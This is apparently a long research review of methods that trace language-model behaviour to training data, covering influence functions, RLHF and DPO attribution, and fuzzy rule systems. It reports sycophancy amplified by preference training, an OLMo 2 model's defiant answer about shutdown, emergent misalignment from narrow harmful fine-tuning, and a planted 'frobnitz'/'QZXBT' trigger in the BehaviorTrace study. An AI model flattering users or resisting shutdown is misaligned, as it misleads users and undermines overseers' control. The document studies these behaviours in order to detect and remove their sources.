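In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested several versions of influence functions on two open models with about seven billion parameters each and found that they performed poorly in most settings. In one test, they fine-tuned Llama 2 on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones, then used influence functions to identify the training example that most influenced a harmful answer. The influence functions ranked a harmful example first at least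 92% of the time when half the examples were harmful, but only 0.1% to 7.3% of the time when 8% were. For an answer about insider trading, one version selected a text about recycling paper as the most influential example.

A much simpler method, which picks the training example whose internal activity is most like the answer's, was right 97.7% of the time in the 8% case. It also did best at matching a sentence to training sentences with the same emotion or grammatical transformation, and at finding training examples with the same hidden trigger phrase. All the methods did well on arithmetic problems.

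These tests don't include retraining the model without each example to measure its effect. Li and colleagues instead assume that the influential examples are those in the same category as the answer, which favours methods that look for resemblance. If one of the 20 harmful examples were missing, the other 19 would probably have taught the model the same thing, so the true effect of each may be small. But the harmful examples certainly mattered as a group, since Llama 2 complied with 90% of harmful requests after training on a mixture that included them and with 0.5% after training on harmless examples alone. An estimate that attributes a harmful answer to a recycling tip is therefore wrong on any reasonable reading.

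They give three reasons for the failures:

- damping makes the inverse Hessian almost the same as a constant, so the formula reduces to comparing two gradients;
- it is unclear when fine-tuning has converged, since the weights keep moving after the loss has levelled off;
- changes in the weights do not reliably correspond to changes in behaviour.

The evidence for the first of these is good, because versions with and without the Hessian got similar results. The evidence for the third is that harmless and harmful fine-tuning both moved the weights by a distance of 0.13 but had completely different effects on safety. This is weaker evidence, because influence functions also use the direction of a movement, and the two fine-tuned models were 0.18 apart, as we would expect if the movements were at right angles. The study also did not test EK-FAC, the approximation to the Hessian used for the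 52-billion-parameter results, so its conclusion may not apply to that method.

### Predicting what retrained models do

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) compares attribution scores with actual retraining while keeping the number of training runs manageable. A researcher trains perhaps a hundred models on random subsets of the data and records their losses on a set of test examples. For each subset D, the attribution method predicts

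loss on x after training on D ≈ sum of the scores, for x, of the examples in D

The LDS is the average rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. A score of 1 means the predictions are always in the right order, and 0 means they are no better than chance. The subsets usually contain a large part of the data, so a good score is evidence about large groups of examples but only weak evidence that the top-ranked example is the right one.

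Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse Hessian altogether. They start at the trained weights and take many small steps, partly random and partly guided by the training loss, while a penalty keeps the weights close to where they began. At each step they record the losses on the training example z and the test example x. The influence is then

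influence of z on x = −covariance(loss on z, loss on x)

If the losses on z and x tend to rise and fall together, giving z more weight in training should lower the loss on x. The method captures some of the curvature that a first-order estimate misses.

The Bayesian method and EK-FAC had similar scores on an image classifier with about two million parameters, trained on small colour photographs. The Bayesian method did slightly better with few training examples and slightly worse with many. On Pythia-14M, a small language model, it scored only 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for a plain comparison of gradients. Kreer and colleagues attribute the low score to the difficulty of sampling weights in language models. The Bayesian method was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC on the largest language models they timed, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters. They did not retrain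 those models, so the method's accuracy at that size is unknown.

They repeated the whole image experiment five times with different random seeds, and the scores varied substantially between runs. They conclude that either the LDS is unreliable or influence functions in general don't capture the true effect of individual examples.

*STRIDE* treats attribution more like pooled testing for a disease, in which a laboratory mixes many people's samples and works out from the positive pools who is infected. Dagli and colleagues assign the training examples to up to 1,000 overlapping groups. For each group they train a small correction to the model's internal activity that improves its predictions on that group and leaves other texts alone. The correction is meant to imitate extra training on the group, so no retraining is necessary. They then measure how much each correction changes the loss on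 a test text, and look for a short list of examples that explains the changes:

minimise ½ × (measured changes − sums of individual scores)² + λ × (total size of the scores)

The second term pushes most scores to zero. If only about 50 of the 11.4 million examples matter, roughly 50 × ln(11,400,000/50) ≈ 617 measurements are needed, based on the mathematics of sparse signals, so 1,000 groups should be enough.

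Dagli and colleagues checked the scores by training language models of four sizes from scratch and comparing the predictions with results for 256 subsets of the data. *STRIDE* had the highest linear datamodeling score (LDS) at every model size.

| Method | 286 million parameters | 1.38 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (TF-IDF) | 0.084 | 0.089 |
| Compressed gradients (LoGRA) | 0.113 | 0.114 |
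| Learned similarity (AirRep) | 0.141 | too slow to run |
| STRIDE | 0.158 | 0.167 |

This is an improvement, but a correlation of 0.167 corresponds to only about 3% of the variation in rank. Some of the rest comes from randomness in training that no method could predict. The standard deviation across test texts was 0.131, so for some outputs the predictions must have been almost useless.

The method also assumes that the effects of examples add up and that only a few examples matter. The first assumption fails for redundant examples, as it did for the switches of the OR lamp. Dagli and colleagues report that influence was concentrated on a small fraction of the examples in their data, but even 0.1% of 11.4 million is 11,400, far more than 50.

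### Finding the data behind a trait

Developers often want to explain a tendency and not one particular answer. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, therefore replace the output in the influence formula with the strength of a concept inside the model. They find a direction v in the model's internal activity that corresponds to, say, "evil", and calculate

influence of z on the concept = (gradient of activity along v)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the loss on z)

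Kowal and colleagues compared Concept Influence with ordinary influence functions on four fine-tuning datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained one kind of bad material: extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or faulty mathematics. Training on such narrow material can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. With each method, they ranked the examples by influence, removed either the most or the least influential ones, retrained the model and had another model rate its answers for evil from 0 to 100. On all four datasets, the ratings changed more predictably when the examples were ranked by Concept Influence.

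For insecure code, training on all the data gave a rating near 1, while training on only the most influential 10–20% gave a rating about ten times higher. Some of that increase probably came from leaving out the harmless half of the data. The result is still stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers used the scores to choose training examples and then trained on them.

The more accurate method took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, not counting the time needed to prepare the Hessian. A shortcut that only measures how strongly each training text activates the direction v took 57 seconds. The shortcut was often competitive, but it sometimes failed completely on the faulty mathematics, where the training material looks nothing like the evil answers it leads to.

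On a real collection of conversations, the shortcut did best. Fine-tuning the base model Qwen2-7B on the whole collection raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that the shortcut ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score with an evil rating of 0.8. Developers may therefore not need a full influence calculation to clean a dataset, especially when the bad examples resemble the bad behaviour.

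### Training on the answer

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, turn the question round. They take a text that the model has generated and make two copies of the model, one trained for ten steps to make the text more likely and one trained to make it less likely. The score of a training example is the difference between its losses in the two copies:

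score of z = |loss on z in the first copy − loss on z in the second copy|

The reasoning is that if learning z affects the answer, learning the answer should also affect z. Influence functions are symmetric in the same way, because swapping the two gradients doesn't change the result.

Berdoz and colleagues used a different test from the LDS. They trained small GPT-2-style models on Wikipedia abstracts and on old books, then selected the highest-scoring training examples for a generated text. They gave the model one more training step on those examples and measured how much the probability of the text changed. With the top 20 examples from the books, it changed by 471%, compared with 259% for examples found by searching for similar meaning and 43% for random examples. On Wikipedia, ordinary keyword search did better than their method when only the top example counted.

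This test favours the method somewhat, since both rely on small extra training steps. It also measures the effect of seeing an example again, which differs from the effect of never having seen it. A more convincing check was to remove the top 20, 50 or 100 examples and retrain from scratch. This raised the loss on the generated texts more than removing the examples chosen by the other methods did, but the check covered only four texts and a training set of two million tokens. The method also requires two passes through the entire training set for every answer, so it is impractical for large commercial models.

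### Invented articles

With real training data, researchers rarely know which document an output came from, because the same fact may appear in thousands of documents. For the FakeWiki benchmark in *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) used language models to write 3,537 encyclopaedia-style articles about people, places and things that do not exist. They trained nine open models, with one to eight billion parameters, on the articles and several rewritten versions, then asked questions that had not appeared in the training text. A correct answer about an invented person is very unlikely to have come from anywhere else, so the article about that person can be treated as the answer's known source.

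The benchmark also includes "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic and much of its wording but remove or change the facts needed for the answer. A method that relies only on text similarity will tend to rank these highly. The benchmark disguises some questions, for example by putting them in a role-play or asking them indirectly.

Each method's score is how often the right article, or a version with the same facts, appears in its top ten. The best of eleven text-search methods averaged 37.3%. A ranking model that Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier trained for this task reached 52.2%, with 77.2% on plain questions and 17.7% on indirect ones. They trained it on answers with known source articles, a collection that an investigator examining an ordinary model would not have.

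The invented articles show that a family of documents caused an answer, but not which version in the family did. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier warn against treating a high rank as a definitive causal claim. They compared their ranking model only with search methods, not with influence functions. Testing influence functions on the same articles would be very informative, particularly if some models were retrained without selected families.

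### Through fine-tuning to pretraining

Most of an assistant's knowledge comes from pretraining, its initial training. An influence function that covers only the later stage of supervised fine-tuning on example answers cannot trace a fact to the pretraining text the model learned it from.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, join the two stages in one formula:

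influence of z = (gradient of the output)ᵀ × (H_fine + αI)⁻¹ × H_pre⁻¹ × (gradient of the pretraining loss on z)

The last two terms estimate how z moved the pretrained weights. The term with H_fine, the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss, estimates how much of that movement survived fine-tuning. α expresses how close the fine-tuned weights stay to the pretrained ones, and I is the identity matrix.

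Suppose there is a single weight, H_fine is 3 and α is 1. Moving the pretrained weight by 1 then moves the fine-tuned weight by 1/(3 + 1), or a quarter. If fine-tuning had no effect on that weight, H_fine would be 0 and the fine-tuned weight would also move by 1. Pretraining should therefore leave the clearest traces in whatever fine-tuning did not need to change.

The weak point is α, a closeness condition that Bao and colleagues add after the fact, although the actual fine-tuning did not include it. The approach seems reasonable for light fine-tuning but less so for long training that moves the weights far from their starting values. The formula also does not cover the further stages that preference data and rollouts add.

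Calculating a gradient for every pretraining text would take about as much compute as another training pass through the whole dataset. Bao and colleagues therefore first select texts close in meaning to the question and calculate influence only for those. On their fact-tracing benchmark, the two-stage formula beat the ordinary one. But a text that shaped the answer without resembling the question gets no score, so the method might find the source of a fact more easily than the source of a habit or a tone.

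### Documents, groups and themes

Tracing an answer to a single document is most realistic when the document is distinctive and the model has largely memorised it. In another experiment, Dagli and colleagues hid copies of test problems in a small model's fine-tuning data. The model then solved more than 80% of the leaked problems without improving much on others. A gradient method found 62% of the leaked copies, and combining it with *STRIDE* raised this to 74%, compared with about 1% by chance.

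Searching by resemblance found even more copies, but it found 94% of the copies for problems the model had not memorised, compared with 90% for problems it had. It detected that the text was in the training data, whether or not the text had affected the model. The difference between being in the training data and affecting the model could decide a copyright dispute or an investigation of leaked test questions.

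Groups of training examples are easier to trace than single examples, mainly because it is practical to remove a group and retrain the model. The results for harmful examples and for Concept Influence are convincing for this reason. Retraining OLMo 3 without its lighthouse stories would be the same kind of test. These tests measure the effect of the whole group, but not how much each example contributed.

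Current methods can trace most pretraining influence only to broad themes, and even these can mislead. When the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 gave a defiant answer about being shut down, *STRIDE* traced it to legal advice for contractors during a US government shutdown. The advice could have contributed, since it tells contractors to keep working until they receive a written order to stop, but it is at least as likely that the method matched the word "shutdown". Fiction about machines that want to survive is a more natural explanation for the answer, but there is no good way to choose between these explanations without retraining.

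## Experiments that tie behaviour to human feedback and rewards

Human feedback is harder to remove from a language model's training than a particular text. Retraining without the text takes a lot of compute, but it is clear what to leave out. In RLHF with a separate reward model, feedback reaches the language model only through the reward model's scores. Training on those scores changes the language model, which then generates the next rollouts, so later training data also depend on earlier feedback.

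### One comparison's path through RLHF

Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Answer A agrees, answer B politely corrects the mistake, and an annotator prefers A. This is a small push towards sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with users or flatter them when it shouldn't. The reward model trains on the comparison by reducing the Bradley–Terry loss:

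loss = −log σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

As before, r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores, and σ(r_A − r_B) is the estimated probability that people prefer A. Training raises r_A and lowers r_B with a weight of 1 − σ(r_A − r_B). If A already scores 1 point higher, that probability is 73%, so the weight is 0.27. The weight would be 0.5 if the scores were equal and 0.05 if A were 3 points ahead.

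The same choice by the same annotator can therefore have a large effect on the reward model or almost none, depending on what the model has already learned from other comparisons. If hundreds of those comparisons favour agreement, removing this one changes almost nothing, as with one switch of the OR lamp. Training on the choice also changes weights that the reward model uses for other answers, so scores on unrelated topics can change too.

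In the next step, the language model answers a large number of prompts. For a prompt x and an answer y, reinforcement learning tries to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β × log( p(y | x) / p_start(y | x) )

where p is the probability that the current model gives the answer, p_start is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the penalty for drifting away from it. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times as likely loses 0.1 × ln 20 ≈ 0.3 points. The reward model scores the answer as a whole, so training can also reinforce turns of phrase that no annotator judged, which may be part of the story behind OpenAI's goblins.

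Even with the penalty, a small bias in the human comparisons can become a large one in the model's answers. This objective is maximised when each answer's probability is proportional to p_start × exp(r/β). Suppose half of the starting model's answers agree with the user, and these score 0.2 higher than the rest, which corresponds to people preferring them only 55% of the time. With β at 0.1, the odds of agreement would rise by a factor of exp(0.2/0.1) ≈ 7.4, so 88% of the answers would agree. Actual training may stop well short of this solution.

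*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this kind of amplification in general. According to a summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), whether training makes a model more or less agreeable depends on whether the starting model's more agreeable answers tend to receive higher rewards. A comparison unrelated to agreement could therefore increase it, for example by teaching the reward model to favour a warm tone that agreeable answers also tend to have.

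Finally, the updated model writes new rollouts, the reward model scores them, and the cycle repeats. The methods in the previous section assume a fixed set of training data, which doesn't exist here. To measure the effect of the Great Wall comparison exactly, a developer would have to leave it out, retrain the reward model and repeat all the reinforcement learning, ideally several times.

### Does human feedback make models agreeable?

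Testing a whole training stage or reward is much easier than testing a single comparison. Researchers often blame sycophancy on annotators who prefer agreement, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human comparisons. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of cases and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers from competing models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries.

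The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user's factual claim was correct. But it reached 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena for moral and interpersonal claims that the graders considered invalid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter them. This seems to describe the data correctly, but the researchers did not train any models on these comparisons, and reinforcement learning can amplify small gaps.

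Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, compared saved copies of three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, from before and after preference training. They used three tests of sycophancy, which gave nine comparisons. The score before preference training was always at least 92% of the score after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the sycophancy was already there after the models had learned to imitate example answers.

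This is good evidence that preference training is not the only source of sycophancy, but weaker evidence that it has little effect. Training on example answers always came first, so preference training could look unimportant because the models had already learned the habit. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that commercial models wrote many of those answers and had themselves gone through preference training. All three open models also learned directly from preferences, without the loop of reward model and rollouts that can amplify a bias.

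To test the effect of rewards, Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a language model write two sets of grading instructions for each, one favouring the value and one favouring its opposite. The instructions favouring social harmony, for example, preferred answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". An AI judge then used the instructions to reward outputs from Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model.

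After 1,000 training steps, the models rewarded for the values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for those rewarded for the opposites. The difference had grown steadily from 0.34 percentage points at step 10 to 2.95. In all 20 pairs, the model rewarded for the values agreed inappropriately more often, which would happen about once in a million tries if either result were equally likely in each pair. Since the two models in a pair differed only in their grading instructions, the rewards must have caused the difference.

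The effect was small, however, even though the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. With 20 randomly selected values, the differences went in both directions. The rewards also came from an AI judge, so the experiment shows that a reward can produce sycophancy, but not that human annotators caused it in any released model.

### Finding bad comparisons

A developer who suspects that some comparisons are biased can look for them by examining the reward model, before reinforcement learning makes the search harder. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested this by adding biased labels to 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. They reversed 6.56% of the labels in one dataset to favour the longer answer, and 4.17% in another to favour the more sycophantic one. They then trained reward models on the altered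 data and used influence functions to estimate how much each comparison increased the models' error on a small set of trusted comparisons.

The influence scores ranked a reversed label above an untouched one 80% of the time for length and 71.1% of the time for sycophancy, where guessing would give 50%. Other scoring methods were right about 60% of the time. This is a clear improvement, but a score still can't show that a particular label was reversed. Only about one label in 24 was reversed in the sycophancy data, so a list of the highest-ranked labels would probably include many that were untouched.

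Min and colleagues also looked for errors in the original labels. They had people check the 100 comparisons that seemed most harmful in the length test. Of these, 47 had the wrong label, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. Influence functions can evidently help clean a dataset, although 38 of these comparisons had the correct label and the other 15 were ties.

The choice of trusted comparisons matters because influence is measured as the effect on error for that set. When the researchers used trusted comparisons from a different dataset, accuracy fell to 62%. They also didn't use the reward models to train a language model, so their results don't show how much a reversed label would have changed a language model's answer.

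Removing training examples that seem to hurt a model does not always improve it much. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) trained a reward model with a billion parameters on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries. Dropping the 10% of pairs that looked most harmful raised accuracy by 1.5%, their best result from pruning. With 1,000 test pairs, this difference is about one standard error, and they report that it was not statistically significant.

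They also compared influence functions with a simpler method that measures how similar two gradients are. The two methods agreed strongly on which examples were worst, but hardly more than chance on which were best. Removing the 30% of examples that the simpler method ranked as most helpful reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the top 30% ranked by influence functions left it about 56% accurate. A more elaborate method is therefore not always better at finding the examples a model learned from.

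### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has a much shorter causal chain, since it needs neither a reward model nor rollouts. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss but replaces the difference in scores with

margin = β × log( p(A | x) / p_start(A | x) ) − β × log( p(B | x) / p_start(B | x) )

The margin measures how far training has shifted the model towards A and away from B. Training again weights each comparison by 1 minus σ(margin), so a comparison has less effect once the model has learned the preference. The training data stay fixed, which makes influence functions easier to justify than in reinforcement learning.

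Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, calculated influence scores for 5,000 comparisons in two small models. A high score meant that training on the comparison should reduce the error on a validation set. They divided the comparisons into three equal groups by score and continued training on each group separately. The group with the highest scores should have been the most useful.

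Training on the middle group worked best. Training on the lowest group made the models worse at predicting new preferences, as expected. Training on the highest group helped at first, but the loss on new comparisons later rose. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The models became extremely confident about a few pairs and less confident about many others, partly because the validation labels were an imperfect guide to what people prefer.

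Exact scores took almost ten hours to compute for the larger of the two models, so Zhang and colleagues developed a substitute that took about five minutes. They used it to select 64% of a larger set of comparisons for Llama 3.1 8B. On one test, the model trained on the selection beat the starting model in 84.0% of judgements, compared with 77.6% for the model trained on everything. The model trained on only the rejected comparisons still beat the starting model in 64.3% of judgements, so those comparisons were useful too.

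The method also selected different comparisons for different models, with more overlap between models from the same family. A comparison's effect therefore depends partly on the model, so a comparison that an audit finds harmful for one model may not be harmful for another trained on the same data.

### Tracing influence through rollouts

For reinforcement learning, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoided most of the circularity by studying one round at a time. They worked with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that collects a batch of rollouts, updates the model on them in small steps and then collects a new batch. Within a round the batch is fixed. They scored each training record by multiplying two gradients:

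influence = (gradient of the chosen target) · (gradient of the training objective on the record)

A positive score means that training on the record should increase the target, which could be the probability of one action or the expected total reward. In a simple game about crossing a frozen lake, the most harmful records tended to be those where the algorithm had misestimated the value of a move, rating some bad moves as good and some good moves as bad.

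Using only one round leaves out any effect on later rollouts, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores lack a clear counterfactual interpretation. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, therefore start from an explicit counterfactual:

effect of z = (target after training without z) − (target after the actual training)

In this definition, training without z includes collecting new rollouts from the changed model. To estimate the effect without rerunning anything, they follow a small change in the weights through each later update. For a model with a single weight, the calculation looks like this:

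change after the next update = (1 − η × curvature) × change + effect of different rollouts

The learning rate η sets the size of an update, and the last term accounts for the different rollouts that the changed model would produce. If that term is zero and η × curvature is 0.1, 35% of the change remains after ten updates and about 0.5% after fifty. If the curvature is negative, the change grows instead.

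Liu and colleagues found that a rollout could look harmful in the short term but prove helpful later. In a spacecraft-landing game, single-round scores also tended to overrate records from late in an episode. The researchers compared the longer-term estimates with actual retraining on two simulated robots. The correlations, measured by the linear datamodeling score, were 0.19 and 0.22. These are still weak, but they are a real improvement on the 0.06 and 0.14 for a method that ignores later updates.

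Leaving out the effect of different rollouts barely changed these scores, which suggests that the hardest part of the problem may not matter much in practice. However, the retraining test covered only two consecutive rounds. Small differences between rollouts have far more time to accumulate in a long training run, and Liu and colleagues caution that this effect may not always be small.

### Better training without a proven cause

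Developers can use all these methods to discard rollouts with negative scores. Hu and colleagues did this while training a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to be less toxic. They removed about half the rollouts in each round and cut total running time to roughly a quarter. On the same kind of task, Liu and colleagues' longer-term method was more than three times as fast as standard training and more than twice as fast as the single-round method.

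In *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) applied similar filtering to mathematics, physics and everyday reasoning. They kept a rollout only if it pushed the model in the same direction as a set of human-preferred solutions, and gave more weight to rollouts with higher scores. Across five models with one to eight billion parameters, the method did significantly better than the methods it was compared with in 36 of 45 settings. One small model answered 46.1% of school mathematics problems correctly with this method, up from 40.3% with ordinary PPO.

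The scores also seem to reflect poor reasoning. Among rollouts with correct final answers, those with negative scores more often contained false steps, nonsense or unexplained leaps. Some rollouts with positive scores had the same faults, so a negative score can suggest poor reasoning but doesn't reliably detect it.

Improved training results are only partial evidence that a method has found the causes of a behaviour. A filter can improve training by removing noise, and a filter that removed different noise might have helped just as much. Shu and colleagues' method also uses worked solutions that the ordinary reward does not, which could explain part of its advantage.

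Random filtering, the control, did worse than filtering by influence scores in the experiments by both Hu and Shu, so the scores contain some information about which rollouts help. But this comparison only covers the effect of a group of rollouts on a chosen target. It doesn't show which rollout in the group made the difference, or which rollouts taught the model some other habit, such as putting lighthouses in its stories. To check whether a method can find those rollouts, researchers need a behaviour whose source they already know.

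### BehaviorTrace

In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) built such a test, BehaviorTrace. The planted behaviour was to reply with the made-up word "QZXBT" when a prompt contained another made-up word, "frobnitz". Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, first trained on ten examples of this association and then went through 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, with 16 rollouts per step. During the first 200 steps, half the rollouts were eligible for a large bonus if they contained "QZXBT". The rollouts that received the bonus were the known causes that the attribution methods had to find.

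Nautiyal ran the whole procedure three times, changing only the random seed. The trained models gave the planted reply to 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts.

An earlier, closely matched experiment tested for causation by retraining without the rewarded rollouts. This reduced the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on the three seeds, while removing the same number of other rollouts made no difference. One model still gave the planted reply about 65% of the time, because the ten initial examples had already taught it the association. The bonus in that experiment also lasted throughout training, so the results do not transfer perfectly, but they are good evidence that such rollouts reinforce the behaviour.

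In the first test, Nautiyal ranked the training steps, gave each rollout the score of its step, and measured what share of the top-ranked rollouts had received the bonus. For targeted methods, which compare each step's gradient with the gradient of producing "QZXBT", the share was about 40%, over four times the chance rate of roughly 9%. Taken alone, this result would suggest that the targeted methods work.

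But a control that ranked the steps only by gradient size, with no reference to "QZXBT", did about as well. It reached 4.2 to 4.5 times chance and beat the best targeted method on two of the three seeds.

| | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ranking steps:** chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| Best targeted method | 40.4% | 39.2% | 42.1% |
| Gradient size alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
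| **Ranking rollouts, fluency controlled:** chance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient direction | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |

The reason lies in the training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

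If all four answers to a prompt get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Giving one answer a bonus of 8 and the others 0 makes the advantages about 1.73 and −0.58. The bonus created large gradients where there would otherwise have been none, so any method sensitive to gradient size could find those steps. Among the early steps where the model was learning, every method was within about three percentage points of chance. Because all 16 rollouts in a step got the same score, even a perfect ranking could hardly have done better.

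Nautiyal then calculated a separate gradient for each rollout. The training logs did not contain the original texts, so this test used new replies from a copy of the model saved at step 100. It checked whether a method would rank a reply with "QZXBT" above another reply to the same prompt without it.

By then, between 82% and 93% of the replies contained the word, so a reply without it was unusual for this model. A method could therefore appear to detect the behaviour when it only measured fluency, the probability the model assigned to the reply. On seed 2, fluency alone ranked 72.4% of the pairs correctly, compared with 66.9% for the best targeted method.

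To control for this, Nautiyal removed the part of each score that fluency could predict. As a check, Nautiyal also compared only replies with similar fluency, where there were enough of them. The target was the difference between two sentences identical except for the planted word, so their general fluency cancelled out.

With these controls, the direction of the gradient did better than chance on two seeds, and so did its size, but not on the same two. On seed 1, a new sample of replies from the same saved model lowered the score for direction from 0.624 to 0.526, which was no longer distinguishable from chance, so a single run of the experiment could have produced either a success or a failure.

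Nautiyal proposes that anyone testing attribution in reinforcement learning should:

- check that the method beats a ranking by gradient size alone;
- work out the best possible score in advance, to see whether the test leaves room for success;
- make sure the gradients cover the relevant parts of the model;
- build the target from places where the behaviour actually occurs;
- compare the method with fluency and control for it;
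- repeat the experiment with several seeds and several samples of replies.

The third item comes from a mistake in an earlier version of BehaviorTrace, which recorded only the first 65,536 values of each gradient and missed the planted word entirely. The fourth is about context, since gradients for "QZXBT" within real replies resembled one another on all three seeds but did not resemble the gradient for "QZXBT" placed artificially at the start of a reply. This suggests that methods may work better if they score the few words in which a behaviour appears instead of the whole rollout.

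BehaviorTrace doesn't refute the filtering results, which concern general usefulness and mostly come from PPO. Nautiyal did not test the longer-term estimates of Liu and colleagues, and tested only one method on individual rollouts. The problem with gradient size may also occur only in algorithms that divide by the group's standard deviation. A plain text search would have found "QZXBT" almost perfectly, but sycophancy has no single word to search for. Nautiyal leaves open whether attribution can trace a behaviour spread across a whole reply.

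## Tests of fuzzy-rule systems and of fuzzy logic inside transformers

Fuzzy systems should be much easier to trace than reinforcement learning because they consist of explicit rules. Researchers often call them interpretable for this reason, but the word covers three separate claims:

- anyone can trace the arithmetic from the inputs to the output;
- labels such as "cool" mean what they say;
- a person can follow the whole rule base.

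The arithmetic is traceable in almost any fuzzy system. The other two claims are reasonable for a small system that an expert wrote by hand, but they often fail when a computer learns the rules from data.

### A heater with two rules

The earlier fan controller was a Takagi–Sugeno–Kang (TSK) system, in which each rule's conclusion is a number or formula rather than a vague term such as "high". The usual form, given by Wu, Lin and colleagues (2019) in *On the Functional Equivalence of TSK Fuzzy Systems to Neural Networks*, multiplies a rule's membership degrees instead of taking the lowest.

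Suppose a heater has two rules:

- if the room is cool, run at 80% of full power;
- if the room is hot, run at 10%.

Each label has a bell-shaped (Gaussian) membership function:

membership = exp( −(temperature − centre)² / (2 × width²) )

"Cool" has its centre at 15 °C, "hot" has its centre at 30 °C, and both have a width of 5. At 22 °C the calculation is:

| | "Cool" rule | "Hot" rule |
|---|---|---|
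| Firing strength | exp(−49/50) = 0.375 | exp(−64/50) = 0.278 |
| Normalised weight | 0.574 | 0.426 |
| Conclusion | 80 | 10 |
| Term in the output | about 46 | about 4 |
| Output without the rule | 10 | 80 |

The output is 0.574 × 80 + 0.426 × 10, or about 50.2% of full power. The two terms are the rules' exact shares of the output, without the approximation that influence functions and attribution graphs require.

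As with the fan, a rule's share of the output differs from its counterfactual effect, but here the two also have opposite signs. The "hot" rule supplies about 4 of the 50 points, yet without it the heater would run at 80%, so its effect is to lower the output by about 30 points. Computing Shapley values would also require choosing an output for when both rules are missing, because the output formula then divides zero by zero.

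The weights can also hide that neither rule fits. At 60 °C, the "hot" rule's firing strength is only about 0.00000002 because 60 is so far from 30, so the room barely counts as hot under the rule's definition. The "cool" rule's firing strength is far smaller, so the "hot" rule gets almost all the weight and the heater still behaves sensibly.

### The same operation as attention

Cui, Wu and Xu (2021), in *Curse of Dimensionality for TSK Fuzzy Neural Networks*, point out that normalising Gaussian firing strengths is a softmax, the operation that turns attention scores into attention weights. Each rule has a score Z, the exponent in its firing strength. In the heater, Z is −0.98 for "cool" and −1.28 for "hot", so

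weight of "cool" = exp(−0.98) / (exp(−0.98) + exp(−1.28)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.30)) = 0.574

Only the 0.30 difference between the scores matters. The scores here come from the distance between the temperature and the centre of each label, whereas an attention head computes them from queries and keys.

TSK systems are also equivalent to a kind of neural network called a mixture of experts, in which a gating network decides how much weight to give each of several smaller models. Wu and colleagues show that the two compute exactly the same function if

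- the fuzzy system uses Gaussian membership functions and multiplies the membership degrees;
- the gating network gives each expert the score Z of the matching rule;
- each expert produces the same output as the conclusion of that rule.

This is the classic 1991 mixture of experts, which averages the outputs of all its experts, whereas OLMoE sends each token to only a few. We could rename the heater's rules "expert 1" and "expert 2" without changing any output. The arithmetic would be just as traceable, so if the fuzzy version is easier to understand, the reason must be its labels and small size.

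### When one rule takes all the weight

If the heater had 100 inputs instead of one, and each put the "cool" rule's score 0.30 further above the "hot" rule's, the total gap would be 30. The "hot" rule's weight would then fall from 0.426 to about one part in ten trillion. Cui and colleagues call this saturation. In their example, three rules with scores of −0.1, −0.5 and −0.3 have weights of 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33. Multiplying the scores by 100 raises the first rule's weight to almost exactly 1.

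Trained systems showed the same pattern. In one with 60 rules and 400 inputs describing book reviews, a few rules had high average weights and most contributed almost nothing. Further training did not change this. On random data, adding more rules did not always increase the number that fired.

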